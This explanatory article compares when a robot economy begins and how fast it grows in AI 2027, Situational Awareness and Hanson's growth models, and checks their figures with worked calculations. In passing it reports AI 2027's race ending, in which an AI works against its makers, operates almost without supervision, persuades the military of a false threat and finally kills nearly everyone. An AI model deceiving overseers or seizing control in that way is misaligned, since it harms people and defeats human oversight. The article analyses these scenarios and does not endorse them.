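# When the robot economy begins, and how fast it grows, in AI 2027, Situational Awareness and similar scenarios

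## What is a robot economy, and how is its growth measured?

A robot economy is the set of robots, factories, mines and power plants that AI runs and that robots mostly build. Forecasters count it separately from the human economy, where people still do the work. No robot economy exists so far. Writers on AI are interested in it because robots can help build factories that make more robots, which then build more factories. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, uses the term "industrial explosion" for the accelerating growth in physical production that could follow once AI and robots can do all the work in that loop. Forethought expects the machines to reproduce as a collection, with many machines across many factories making parts for one another, so no single robot has to copy itself.

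### Two documents, and what their dates mean

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a series of essays published in June 2024, is the earlier of the two best-known accounts. Leopold Aschenbrenner had researched economic growth at Oxford and then worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024). He extends trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the cognitive work people do) is "strikingly plausible" by 2027. In his account, AGI first automates AI research, which leads to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Superintelligence then solves robotics. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he expects factories to move from human management to AI directing human workers, and soon afterwards to robots alone. He states the resulting growth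 as a rate for the whole economy.

The second account, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), is a story about one possible future, told month by month through 2027 and then year by year. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and it has two endings. In the race ending, development continues and misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, takes over. In the slowdown ending, humans stay in control. Robots multiply in special economic zones, where governments waive regulation and AI plans factory construction.

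A scenario has to give specific dates and numbers even when its authors are unsure of them. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and knew that many of the details were unlikely. They did try to give their real view of the overall timing, but the year in the title is a mode, the single most likely year, and readers have often mistaken it for a median.

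The mode of a forecast is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to 2026, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. Forecasts of new technology tend to have this lopsided shape, since an invention can arrive only a little earlier than expected but may arrive much later.

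In *Timelines Forecast*, one of the published forecasts behind AI 2027, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the first superhuman coder would appear. They meant an AI that does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The story puts this in March 2027, but the forecasters' medians were later. Lifland's was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to some time after 2050, Jurkovic's was 2028, and that of three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch was 2033. Still, 2027 was among the most likely years in every underlying model. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's prose, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people might read it as an 80th-percentile fast case.

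The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers had exaggerated the change in its forecasts by comparing the old mode with new medians. Between the scenario's publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. The group has revised its forecasts again since then.

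Robots come at the end of a series of stages (coder, researcher, superintelligence, factories). A scenario that gives each stage its most likely length will usually finish before the median date for the whole series, because a stage can run over its most likely length by much more than it can run under. The growth rate is a separate claim, so a forecaster could be wrong by five years about when robots start to build factories and still be right about how fast the factories multiply afterwards.

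### Why factories do not multiply already

Factories already make machines for other factories, but economists usually explain that the loop is not running today because of labour. A society can build up capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment, by investing part of its output, but it cannot increase its number of workers in the same way. If a workshop with a hundred machines and a hundred operators buys a second hundred machines without adding operators, it gains something, since each operator can now use a better or more specialised machine, but much less than it gained from the first hundred.

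Economists write this as a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review of the arguments for and against very fast growth, use a common one:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here Y is output, L is labour, K is capital and A is the level of technology. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. Doubling output through capital alone would take about ten times as much capital.

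Wear then brings the process to a halt. Suppose an economy with 300 units of capital produces 100 units a year, invests a fifth of that and loses 5% of its capital to wear. It invests 20 and loses 15, so its capital grows. With 600 units of capital, it would produce 123 and invest about 25, but lose 30 to wear, so its capital would shrink. The economy settles at roughly 450 units of capital and 113 of output, where all investment goes into replacing what wears out. Any growth after that has to come from more people or better technology.

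If machines can do the work of L as well as K, investment can buy workers as well as equipment. Doubling both inputs doubles output (2^0.7 × 2^0.3 = 2), and each addition yields as much as the one before, so growth no longer slows to a stop. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats this "artificial labour" as a stock that grows through investment, and defines breakaway as the point where the savings from capital and artificial labour are enough to pay for further automation.

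Such an economy's growth rate depends on how much it saves and what a machine worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate what it would take to grow more than 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, with technology held constant. A machine that does one person's work must cost no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output saved. At their estimate of about $15,000 per machine worker, saving 20% is enough, and Western countries have saved that much. If the cost doubles to $30,000, the required share rises to about 32%. However, the $15,000 is an estimate for computing hardware that matches a human brain, without arms, motors or batteries, so it fits a digital office worker better than a robot on a building site.

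Technology would probably improve too, and growth could then speed up. More output pays for more research as well as more machines, and better technology raises the output of every machine. Erdil and Besiroglu find that standard models of research-led growth predict acceleration even if ideas become steadily harder to find. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result in a different way. It finds that data and capital each produce only limited growth alone, but together they push output to infinity in finite time. No physical economy can do that, so the result is a reason to expect growth to accelerate, but it can't be used to estimate where the acceleration would end.

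For most of history, more food meant more people, so labour expanded with output and growth accelerated over the long run. When birth rates fell in richer countries, labour no longer expanded with output, and growth in world output stopped accelerating around the middle of the twentieth century. Erdil and Besiroglu count this history in favour of the argument, though they note that scholars dispute both the old data and the explanation.

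The labour argument depends on robots being able to do all tasks. If one task in ten still needs a person, that task limits growth, because the supply of labour is again fixed. Land and energy can also limit growth, because investment does not expand their supply as readily. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, and warn that the prediction applies economic models well outside the range where anyone has tested them. The labour argument is a good reason to expect a fully automated economy to grow much faster than ours, but it does not establish how fast, or when full automation will come.

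### Doubling time

People who write about fast growth often prefer doubling times to percentages. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to become twice as large. If something grows by a fraction g each year, it reaches twice its size after T years, where (1 + g)^T = 2. Solving for T gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. For 30% a year, T = 0.693 / 0.262, or 2.6 years.

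| Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years |
| 3.5% | 20 years |
| 12% | about 6 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years |
| 100% | 1 year |
| 300% | 6 months |

The twenty-year row matches the doubling time that *AI 2027* uses for the present human economy. The six-year row matches the time the world's stock of robots most recently took to double, according to Forethought. The last row is easy to misread, because an economy that doubles twice in a year ends it four times as large, which is growth of 300%, not 200%.

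The formula assumes that g stays constant. In an industrial explosion, g would rise, so each doubling would take less time than the last. A statement such as "the robot economy doubles in a year" therefore describes growth at one moment. Anyone who projects that rate forward assumes that robots and factories get no easier to build and that nothing they need runs short.

### Robots made, robots in existence, and the whole economy

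The meaning of a doubling time also depends on what is doubling. Three quantities come up in this debate, and they can grow at quite different rates: the number of robots made in a year (output), the number in existence (the stock), and the size of the whole robot economy, measured here as the value of everything it produces in a year, including steel, electricity, buildings and machine tools.

Imagine a robot economy that starts with a million robots. It makes 100,000 more in its first year, its annual robot production doubles every year, and no robot wears out. Each robot is worth $50,000. Everything else the economy produces is worth $95 billion in the first year and grows by 20% a year.

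| Year | Robots made in the year | Robots in existence at year's end | Value of all production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1.1 million | $100 billion |
| 2 | 200,000 | 1.3 million | $124 billion |
| 3 | 400,000 | 1.7 million | $157 billion |
| 4 | 800,000 | 2.5 million | $204 billion |

Between the third and fourth years, robot output grows by 100%, the stock by 47% and the economy by 30%. At those rates, the doubling time is one year, 1.8 years or 2.6 years, depending on which quantity is measured.

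The gap between growth in output and growth in the stock changes over time. If output kept doubling every year, new robots would soon far outnumber the original million, and the stock would double every year as well. But the stock can also double while output stays flat. A factory that makes the same number of robots every year doubles the total it has made between the end of its first year and the end of its second, so a quick early doubling of the stock may show only that there were few robots to begin with.

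The main sources measure growth differently. Aschenbrenner gives a growth rate for the whole economy. *AI 2027* gives a monthly figure for new robots and a doubling time for the economy of the special zones. Forethought defines its doubling time by the stock of robots and other machines that do physical work, counted by number. However, one of its estimates compares the monetary value of a factory's yearly production with that of its equipment.

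The robot economy begins as a tiny part of the world economy, so growth figures for the two need to be compared carefully. Suppose the robot economy starts at 1% of world output and doubles every year, while the human economy grows at 3% a year. World output then grows by only 4% in the first year. Its annual growth first exceeds 30% in the seventh year, when the robot economy also overtakes the human one. The robot economy could therefore double every year for several years while world growth remained unremarkable.

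## When does Situational Awareness expect robot-driven growth, and how fast?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects robot-driven growth during the 2030s. He gives years for AGI and superintelligence, but he doesn't say when mass production of robots would begin or how many robots there would be at any date. Readers have to infer a more exact timeline from the earlier stages.

### From AGI to robot factories

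The sequence starts with AI that can do the job of an AI researcher, which Aschenbrenner thinks could exist by the end of 2027. The job consists of reading papers, writing code and running experiments on computers, so AI can take it over without robots. He estimates that by then there will be enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. These AI researchers would compete for the computing power that experiments need, so he doesn't expect a workforce a million times larger to make progress a million times faster. He estimates that progress would be about ten times faster, which would fit a decade of improvement into a year and produce superintelligence in 2028.

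He also gives a slower path, in case parts of the job prove hard to automate. On that path, AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026/27 and by three times or more in 2027/28. The tenfold speed-up and superintelligence both come in 2028/29. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he says superintelligence could arrive as late as the end of the decade.

Situational Awareness then expects superintelligent AI to turn to other fields, including robotics. It gives no date for when AI would replace human managers in directing factory workers, or for when robots would replace those workers. While people still did the physical work, AI could reorganise production, but the supply of workers would limit output, as it does today.

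Aschenbrenner used to think that robots would hold all this back, because they lag so far behind AI that works on a computer. He changed his mind after concluding that robotics is mainly a machine-learning problem. He thinks the hardware is well on the way to being good enough, but robots lack the software to control it. Language models could learn from the text of the whole internet, but no record of robot movements exists on that scale. Researchers have to work around this, for instance by training a model that already handles images and text on artificial data or in simulation. If people haven't solved the problem before AGI arrives, he expects the automated researchers to solve it.

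Aschenbrenner still allows for "a few years of delay", for three reasons. The machine-learning problems take time to solve, tests on real machines run more slowly than tests in simulation, and somebody has to build the first large batch of robots before robots can build factories themselves. Extra AI researchers would help most with the software. The rest of the delay depends on the speed of physical work, for which he gives no figures, though he suggests in a footnote that superintelligent AI would do as much research as possible in simulation. His "few years" is therefore more of a guess than his dates for AI research, where he works through the number of chips and the trend in algorithms. It also depends on whether he is right about the hardware, which data on robot production can help to test.

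If "a few years" means two to four years after superintelligence, and superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2029, robots would begin to build factories between 2030 and 2033. Aschenbrenner never states this range, but it fits his expectation that the 2030s will be the decade of extreme technological progress.

A critic writing in Lawfare in August 2024 compared Aschenbrenner's first date with a survey of AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance of automating complex knowledge work such as AI research by 2060, and of automating all labour only in the 2100s. The critic acknowledged that the researchers who chose to respond may not have been typical. Both survey dates may be decades too late, but they are at least forty years apart, whereas Aschenbrenner expects a few years between superintelligence and robot factories. Automating all labour is much harder than building factories, so the two gaps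 aren't directly comparable, but the survey doesn't support the idea that physical work will follow quickly.

### How fast the economy would grow

Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". The two ends of that claim are very far apart:

| Growth per year | Doubling time of the economy | Size after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
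| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 300% (two doublings) | 6 months | about a million times |
| 700% (three doublings) | 4 months | about a billion times |

He doesn't say how long any of these rates would last, and the lower two could hardly last a decade.

These are rates for the whole economy, so the robot economy would have to grow even faster while it was small. Suppose it makes up a tenth of world output and the rest grows at 3% a year. To lift world growth to 30%, the robot economy would have to grow by about 270% in that year, which is nearly two doublings. So even the low end of his claim requires robots and factories to multiply very fast, unless the robot economy has already had several years to become large.

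Aschenbrenner says that such rates follow "fairly straightforwardly" from economists' models. There is support for this in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's review, provided that machines can replace labour very effectively. The objection in Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* is that the prediction of explosive growth depends on a knife edge. In a fully automated economy, output might be

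Y = A × K^α

where A is again the level of technology, K now includes robots and AI as well as ordinary machines, and α measures how strongly output responds to more of them. If α is exactly 1, doubling K doubles output and growth can continue at a constant rate. If α is even slightly below 1, returns diminish and growth eventually slows down. If it is above 1, output heads for infinity.

This is a good objection to anyone who projects the growth forever, but it matters less for the first few decades. Suppose α is 0.95, technology stays the same, and investment at first adds 30% a year to K. After K has grown a thousandfold, investment still adds about 21% a year. With α at 0.8, it adds only 7.5%. So α has to be fairly close to 1 for fast growth to last, but not exactly 1.

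The economist Charles Jones bases his doubts on history. He points out, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Computing became extraordinarily cheap, but it did only some of the work of producing things, and the rest limited output.

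Aschenbrenner accepts this reasoning for the economy as a whole. He agrees that automating most of what workers did in 1800 did not cause explosive growth, because people moved to the tasks that remained, and he says people may still be getting ordinary haircuts while AI research takes off. But he argues that AI research is one small field, which AI can automate completely. This argument works for the step from AGI to superintelligence, but the industrial step also requires robots to do nearly all the remaining physical work. Jones's example is therefore a strong reason to doubt that AI would produce 30% growth without capable robots, but a weaker reason if it has them.

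### Hanson's growth modes

To show that a jump in the growth rate would have precedents, Aschenbrenner gives a table of "growth modes", long periods in which the world economy grew at a roughly steady rate. The right-hand column, added here, shows each doubling time divided by the next.

| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time of the world economy | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
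| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 230,000 years | |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267 times |
| Science and commerce | 1730 | 58 years | 15 times |
| Industry | 1903 | 15 years | 4 times |
| Superintelligence? | 2030 | ???? | |

The last row is Aschenbrenner's. The numbers in the other rows come from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) starts from estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long. Because nobody measured output in the ancient world, De Long inferred it from population estimates, reasoning that most people lived near subsistence for most of history. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer ones based on genetic evidence, which gave him 54 data points over two million years.

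He then looked for a few steadily growing quantities that would add up to this history:

Y(t) = a₁ × 2^(t/230,000) + a₂ × 2^(t/860) + a₃ × 2^(t/58) + a₄ × 2^(t/15)

Here t is time in years, and each a sets the size of one mode at the starting date. The slowest term makes up nearly all of output at first. A faster term starts tiny but doubles more often, so it eventually overtakes the slower ones. Hanson chose the sizes and doubling times that best fit the data, and got an average error of 1.8%. The best single curve of continuous acceleration had an average error of 10%, and it reached infinity in 2004.

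A growth mode "begins to dominate" when it accounts for more of world output than any other mode. 2030 would be extremely early for superintelligence to dominate in that sense. If the new economy made up a thousandth of world output at the start of 2029, it would have to double about every five weeks to match the rest by 2030. Aschenbrenner's 2030 makes more sense as a rough date for the start of the change.

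The evidence for the 58-year row is also weaker than it looks in his table. In the 2000 revision Hanson labelled the row "??" because he found it hard to interpret. It seemed mainly to let the curve bend slowly between farming and industry. He preferred a model that joins an old mode x to a new mode y by the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, the two modes simply add. The larger a is, the more abruptly the economy switches to the faster mode. This model fits the data slightly better with only three modes, which double every 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Under it, the economy now doubles about every 15 years because it is still partway through a slow transition to industry.

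### Can so few transitions support another one?

Hanson forecast the next growth mode by assuming that its speed-up would resemble an earlier one. If it matched the change from hunting to farming, a 15-year doubling time would shrink by a factor of 267, to about three weeks. Matching the two later speed-ups gives doubling times of one year and four years, and a comparison with the growth of animal brains before humans gives about five weeks. In Hanson's preferred model, every comparison gives between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Aschenbrenner's doubling times, from 2.6 years down to some months, fall within the range of Hanson's first model and are at least several times longer than those of his preferred model.

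Hanson estimated the date similarly, by assuming that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode had. His first model gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, and his second gives 1976, 1996 or 2072. Of these seven dates, 2032 is close to 2030, but three had already passed when he revised the paper.

These numbers rest on very little evidence. Both models have eight adjustable quantities, and some of these depend on only a handful of data points. For the whole period before 10,000 BC, Hanson used two population estimates, about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. Those two estimates imply a doubling about every 220,000 years, almost exactly the table's figure for hunting. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson called the data on the early eras "pretty poor".

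The pattern also depends on which modes one counts. In the table that Aschenbrenner uses, the speed-ups shrink from 267 times to 15 and then to 4. If that trend continued, there would be hardly any speed-up next time. Without the "??" row, each mode is over a hundred times faster than the one before, and the same method predicts doubling times of a few weeks. The history doesn't settle which reading is right.

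Hanson tested his models on older data. Using only figures up to 1900, the first model predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The second predicted only 22-fold, because it put the arrival of industry in 2060, while the full data put it in 2020. He concluded that these models estimate growth rates better than dates. But industry was already well under way in 1900, so the test shows that the models can follow a growth mode that has already begun. A test closer to Aschenbrenner's use of the models would give them only data from before 1700 and check whether they showed any sign of industry coming.

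Hanson's preferred model also does badly on the years since 2000. If industry overtook the older mode in 2020, growth that year should have been the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.7% a year, or a doubling every twelve and a half years. AI 2027 uses a doubling time of twenty years for the present economy, so growth seems to have slowed when the model has it speeding up. Twenty-five years is a short time for a model that covers two million, and Hanson's curves already missed swings lasting 500 years or more, but this recent miss still gives no reason to trust the model about the next decade.

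Hanson's forecasts have varied too. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a short message to a mailing list in June 1998, he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years, perhaps within 50 years. The revised version, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000), allowed for a doubling time of two weeks, but its abstract says the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. One reader of Hanson's blog complained that a forecast of "within a century or so" is hard for anyone alive to check. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) draws a milder conclusion from the same eras, that the next step is sustained double-digit growth, with doubling times in years.

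The historical record still supports a more modest argument, that growth could speed up again. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* grants that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern, but still treats Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess. The more important point is that growth has become many times faster before, whether in steps or gradually. Coefficient Giving argues similarly, from what it calls an ignorance perspective, that people who don't understand why growth sped up in the past should leave some probability for it to do so again. Aschenbrenner introduces his table with much the same point, that a shift in the growth regime "is not unprecedented". The table is good enough evidence of that, but it doesn't support 2030 as a date, and it leaves a roughly hundredfold range of possible growth rates.

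### Regulation, resistance and military competition

Aschenbrenner concedes that society could slow the explosion. Regulation might require human lawyers and doctors even where AI did the work better. People might resist the rapid spread of robot factories, or prefer human nannies. All of this would slow GDP growth, so he limits his prediction to the parts of the economy where people remove these barriers.

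He expects military production to be one of those parts. He believes superintelligence will give whoever has it an overwhelming military advantage, which he compares to that of a modern army over a nineteenth-century brigade on horseback. A government that thought a rival was about to build robot armies would have a strong reason to waive its rules, at least for arms factories. Robot production could then multiply in one protected sector while doctors' offices and GDP figures looked fairly normal. The argument is plausible, but it covers only obstacles that governments create, such as permits. Testing robots and building the first ones would still take time.

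The argument also depends on governments seeing the threat and acting in time, and Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have so far been much less accurate than his technological ones. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts, found that by May 2026 events had largely supported what he wrote about computing and electricity, but most of his political expectations had failed or the opposite had happened. The US government had not merged the leading AI companies into a national project, and it had loosened export controls where he expected it to tighten them. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or the end of the decade, and governments may behave differently once AGI exists, but the evidence so far is against assuming that they will mobilise on his schedule.

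Aschenbrenner claims less certainty about this part of the story than the essay's tone suggests. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes, he said that he often tells "the modal story" to be concrete, and that he is very uncertain about how the 2030s will play out. His dates are therefore closer to most likely years than to medians, much like the 2027 in AI 2027. The review doesn't score robots or industrial growth, and even on his faster path there would be little to score before about 2030.

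## What robot output does AI 2027 project, and by when?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, special economic zones in America and China produce a million new robots a month by the end of 2028, about a year after superintelligence arrives. Some eighteen months later, factories are spreading over the land where people live. Robots arrive sooner in the slowdown ending. Aschenbrenner gives growth rates but no robot counts.

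### The race ending

The two endings split in October 2027. Agent-4, an AI built by the fictional American company OpenBrain, seems to be working against its makers, and a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using it. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which OpenBrain starts using in November. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, so superintelligence arrives around December.

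In AI 2027, Agent-5 works almost without supervision by mid-2028, and it persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons. The Chinese AIs make the same argument about America in Beijing. To rearm faster, both countries create networks of special economic zones. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay to do the physical work of building the factories. Agent-5 directs every detail of their work through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, because its designs are generations ahead of anything they know.

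Most of the new capacity is used to build more manufacturing capacity, and the rest makes consumer goods and weapons. This split strongly affects growth, because zones that made only weapons would have a large army after a year but no more factories than before.

The race ending gives no production figures after the million robots a month at the end of 2028, and only describes how much space the robots take up. By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded, so there are new ones around the world. A few human industries still trade with the robot economy, for example by selling it old equipment for scrap. By early 2030, robots and factories have filled the old zones, the new zones and large parts of the ocean. They spread across prairies and icecaps for about three months, and in mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

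### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and goes back to a less capable design whose reasoning people can read. This delays superintelligence by about four months, to April 2028, but not the robots.

America and China announce their zones in February 2028, two months before superintelligence. The best American AI is already better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and it designs robots very quickly. The physical work takes longer, because somebody has to buy and assemble equipment, make the machines and move them to where they are needed.

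This is the only point in either ending where the AI Futures Project calculates robot output. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so a company that bought and converted 10% of the car factories might make 100,000 robots a month, if a robot takes about as much factory capacity as a car. OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, begins to do this. In the scenario's notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that a fraction of a percent of its shares would pay for the factories. Projections in the story then put output at a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

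The zones are running by May. The new robots match or exceed human dexterity for most types of movement, and one can enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, a test proposed by Steve Wozniak. There still aren't enough robots to take everybody's job, and the Pentagon gets the first ones. In June, factories run around the clock with shifts of newly recruited human workers. A treaty between America and China ends the arms race over the summer, but the number of robots and factories keeps growing, and robots are commonplace in 2029.

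| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | around December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Special economic zones | during 2028 | announced in February 2028, running by May |
| A million robots a month | end of 2028 | mid-2028 (projected within the story) |
| Time between superintelligence and a million a month | about 12 months | about 3 months |
| 2029 | zones overcrowded late in the year | robots commonplace |
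| 2030 | zones and large parts of the ocean full | people begin to settle the solar system |

So the slowdown ending, where superintelligence arrives later, reaches a million robots a month half a year earlier. The two figures may not be quite comparable. The mid-2028 figure is a projection that people in the story make in February, and the story never confirms that factories met it. The race ending also seems to count American and Chinese zones together, while the slowdown ending starts from American car factories alone, though that makes the slowdown ending look even faster. AI 2027 probably treats anything from a few months to a year as plausible, and neither date as precise.

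AI 2027 doesn't explain how output gets from 100,000 robots a month to a million. If car factories made one robot in place of each car, a million robots a month would take every car factory in the United States. OpenBrain could also convert other kinds of factory, or the AI could design robots that need much less work to build than a car. A tenfold rise between February and July means output doubles about every six weeks. If robots multiplied only by building more robot factories, and took a year to double, the same rise would take more than three years.

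Nearly all of the first million robots a month must therefore come from factories that people built before the story begins. The same is true in the race ending, which allows more time. The figure is mostly a claim about how fast AI could convert human industry. AI 2027 compares the process to the conversion of factories during the Second World War, which it assumes AI could repeat about five times faster. We can infer very little from the figure about how fast robots could multiply once there were no more factories to convert.

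### What counts as a robot

The million robots a month in the slowdown ending include general-purpose humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that many of the robots can't move around and are new kinds of machine tools or laboratory equipment, such as metal 3D printers far more precise than today's. Large AIs in datacentres can control the robots while they are online. Offline, the robots rely on smaller onboard AIs, which are capable enough for most simple jobs.

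This definition makes a million a month much easier to reach. A car factory that switched to making self-driving cars would add to the total with hardly any conversion. Drones might add even more. The slowdown ending includes drones among the robots built for war, and the race ending has swarms of insect-sized drones by 2029. If those count, a million a month isn't many. AI 2027 doesn't make the much stronger claim that factories will produce a million humanoids a month, each with hands as good as a person's.

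Counting robots by unit also makes the prediction hard to check. A cheap drone and a million-dollar machine tool each count as one robot, so two forecasters could agree on the monthly count and disagree by a factor of a hundred about the size of the robot economy.

### A doubling time of about a year

According to *AI 2027*, the economy of the zones would double in about a year if it were truly autonomous. An autonomous economy would have to mine its own ore and make its own steel, chips and electricity. The zones double faster because they can trade with the human economy instead of doing all of that themselves.

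Trade helps them partly because they can buy things they would otherwise have to make. They can also convert or take apart things that people accumulated over decades, such as factories, vehicles and machine tools. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the effect to be "huge early on" and to fade as the robot economy's needs outgrow what people can supply.

Trade with the human economy speeds up the zones' growth less as they get larger. Suppose the zones have $100 billion worth of machines and buildings and would double that in a year without trade. If they also buy $100 billion worth a year from the human economy, they double in about six months. Once they have $1 trillion worth, the same purchases shorten the doubling time only to about eleven months, and at $10 trillion the purchases make almost no difference. In practice the zones would buy more as they grew, but the human economy can only sell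 so much. AI 2027 projects that the robot economy will need its own raw materials and energy by the time it is as large as the human economy, and that its factories will have prepared for this by producing large numbers of mining machines and solar panels.

If trade were the only factor, growth would be fastest at the start and the doubling time would lengthen towards a year. AI 2027 instead projects that growth will speed up, because the technology keeps improving. It suggests, from comparisons with car factories, plants and insects, that the robot economy might eventually double in a few weeks.

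They summarise the whole story as growth that accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that if the economy now doubles every twenty years, growth one order of magnitude faster means a doubling in two years, and growth two orders faster means a doubling in 0.2 years. They don't work out the figure for 1.5, but by the same method it is

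T = 20 years / 10^1.5 = 20 / 31.6 = 0.63 years

or about 7.6 months. At that rate an economy triples every year. This agrees well enough with a doubling time of "about a year" that trade makes shorter, and it falls within the range that Aschenbrenner gives for the world economy.

### Would this growth fill the oceans by 2030?

The authors don't check whether a million robots a month, growing at this rate, would fill the zones and much of the ocean by early 2030. The calculations below are added here and don't appear in the scenario. If output is a million a month at the end of 2028 and doubles every 7.6 months, then t months later the monthly output is

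1 million × 2^(t/7.6)

and the number of robots made since the end of 2028 is

1 million × (7.6 / ln 2) × (2^(t/7.6) − 1)

| Date | Months since the end of 2028 | Robots made per month | Robots made since the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 0 | 1 million | 0 |
| Late 2029 | 11 | 2.7 million | 19 million |
| Early 2030 | 14 | 3.6 million | 28 million |
| Mid-2030 | 18 | 5.2 million | 46 million |

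Factories would also have made a few million robots during 2028. These numbers are large for robotics but not for manufacturing in general. The United States builds 46 million cars in less than four years, in factories that take up very little of the country.

The scenario's notes allow a rough estimate of the factory space needed. Tesla's Gigafactory Shanghai has about 4.5 million square feet of floor space and produces 750,000 vehicles a year. If a robot needs as much factory floor as a car, making 5.2 million robots a month would take 83 factories of that size. Their combined floor space would be about 35 square kilometres, less than the area of Manhattan.

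Final assembly is only a small part of a robot economy, though, which would also include parts factories, steelworks, mines, solar panels and roads. Most of the zones' effort also goes into new capacity. If all this takes up a thousand times as much space as the assembly floor, the robot economy would cover about 6,700 square kilometres at the end of 2028, roughly the size of Delaware. With a doubling time of 7.6 months, it would cover about 24,000 square kilometres by early 2030, roughly the size of Vermont. That could easily overcrowd the existing zones, so the scenario's description of late 2029 fits the stated growth rate. But 24,000 square kilometres is only about 0.005% of the Earth's surface.

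To fill large parts of the ocean as well, the robot economy would have to grow much faster:

| Share of the Earth's surface covered by early 2030 | Growth needed in 14 months | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (about the size of Spain) | 76 times | 10 weeks |
| 1% | 760 times | 6 weeks |
| 10% | 7,600 times | 5 weeks |

The starting area is a guess, but an error in it wouldn't change the result much. If the zones covered ten times as much land at the end of 2028, they could reach 1% of the Earth's surface with a doubling time of ten weeks instead of six. The scenario therefore requires a doubling time of roughly five to ten weeks, which is three to seven times faster than 7.6 months. In AI 2027's terms, that is an acceleration of 2 to 2.3 orders of magnitude rather than 1.5.

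The mismatch is greatest around the end of 2029. AI 2027 describes the robot economy filling new zones all over the world and large parts of the ocean in about three months, but at the stated growth rate its output would grow by less than a third in that time.

The 1.5 orders of magnitude could describe the world economy as a whole, with the robot economy growing faster inside it. Technology could also have improved so much by 2030 that the robot economy was doubling every few weeks, which AI 2027 considers possible. Either explanation would remove the contradiction, but the zones would still have to go from doubling in something under a year to doubling in five to ten weeks, early enough to keep up that pace for most of 2029. AI 2027 doesn't say which inventions would make this possible. Its example of very fast growth is a new kind of algae that spreads across the oceans and doubles twice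 a day, but it says this would happen "eventually".

At a constant doubling time of 7.6 months, the robot economy would cover 1% of the Earth's surface around early 2035. AI 2027 therefore has it filling the oceans about five years too early for the stated growth rate. The error matters mainly to readers who want to use the dates. The projections of a million robots a month and a one-year doubling time have some reasoning behind them that data can test. The descriptions of 2030 are better treated as an illustration of where such growth would lead.

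### How the dates have moved

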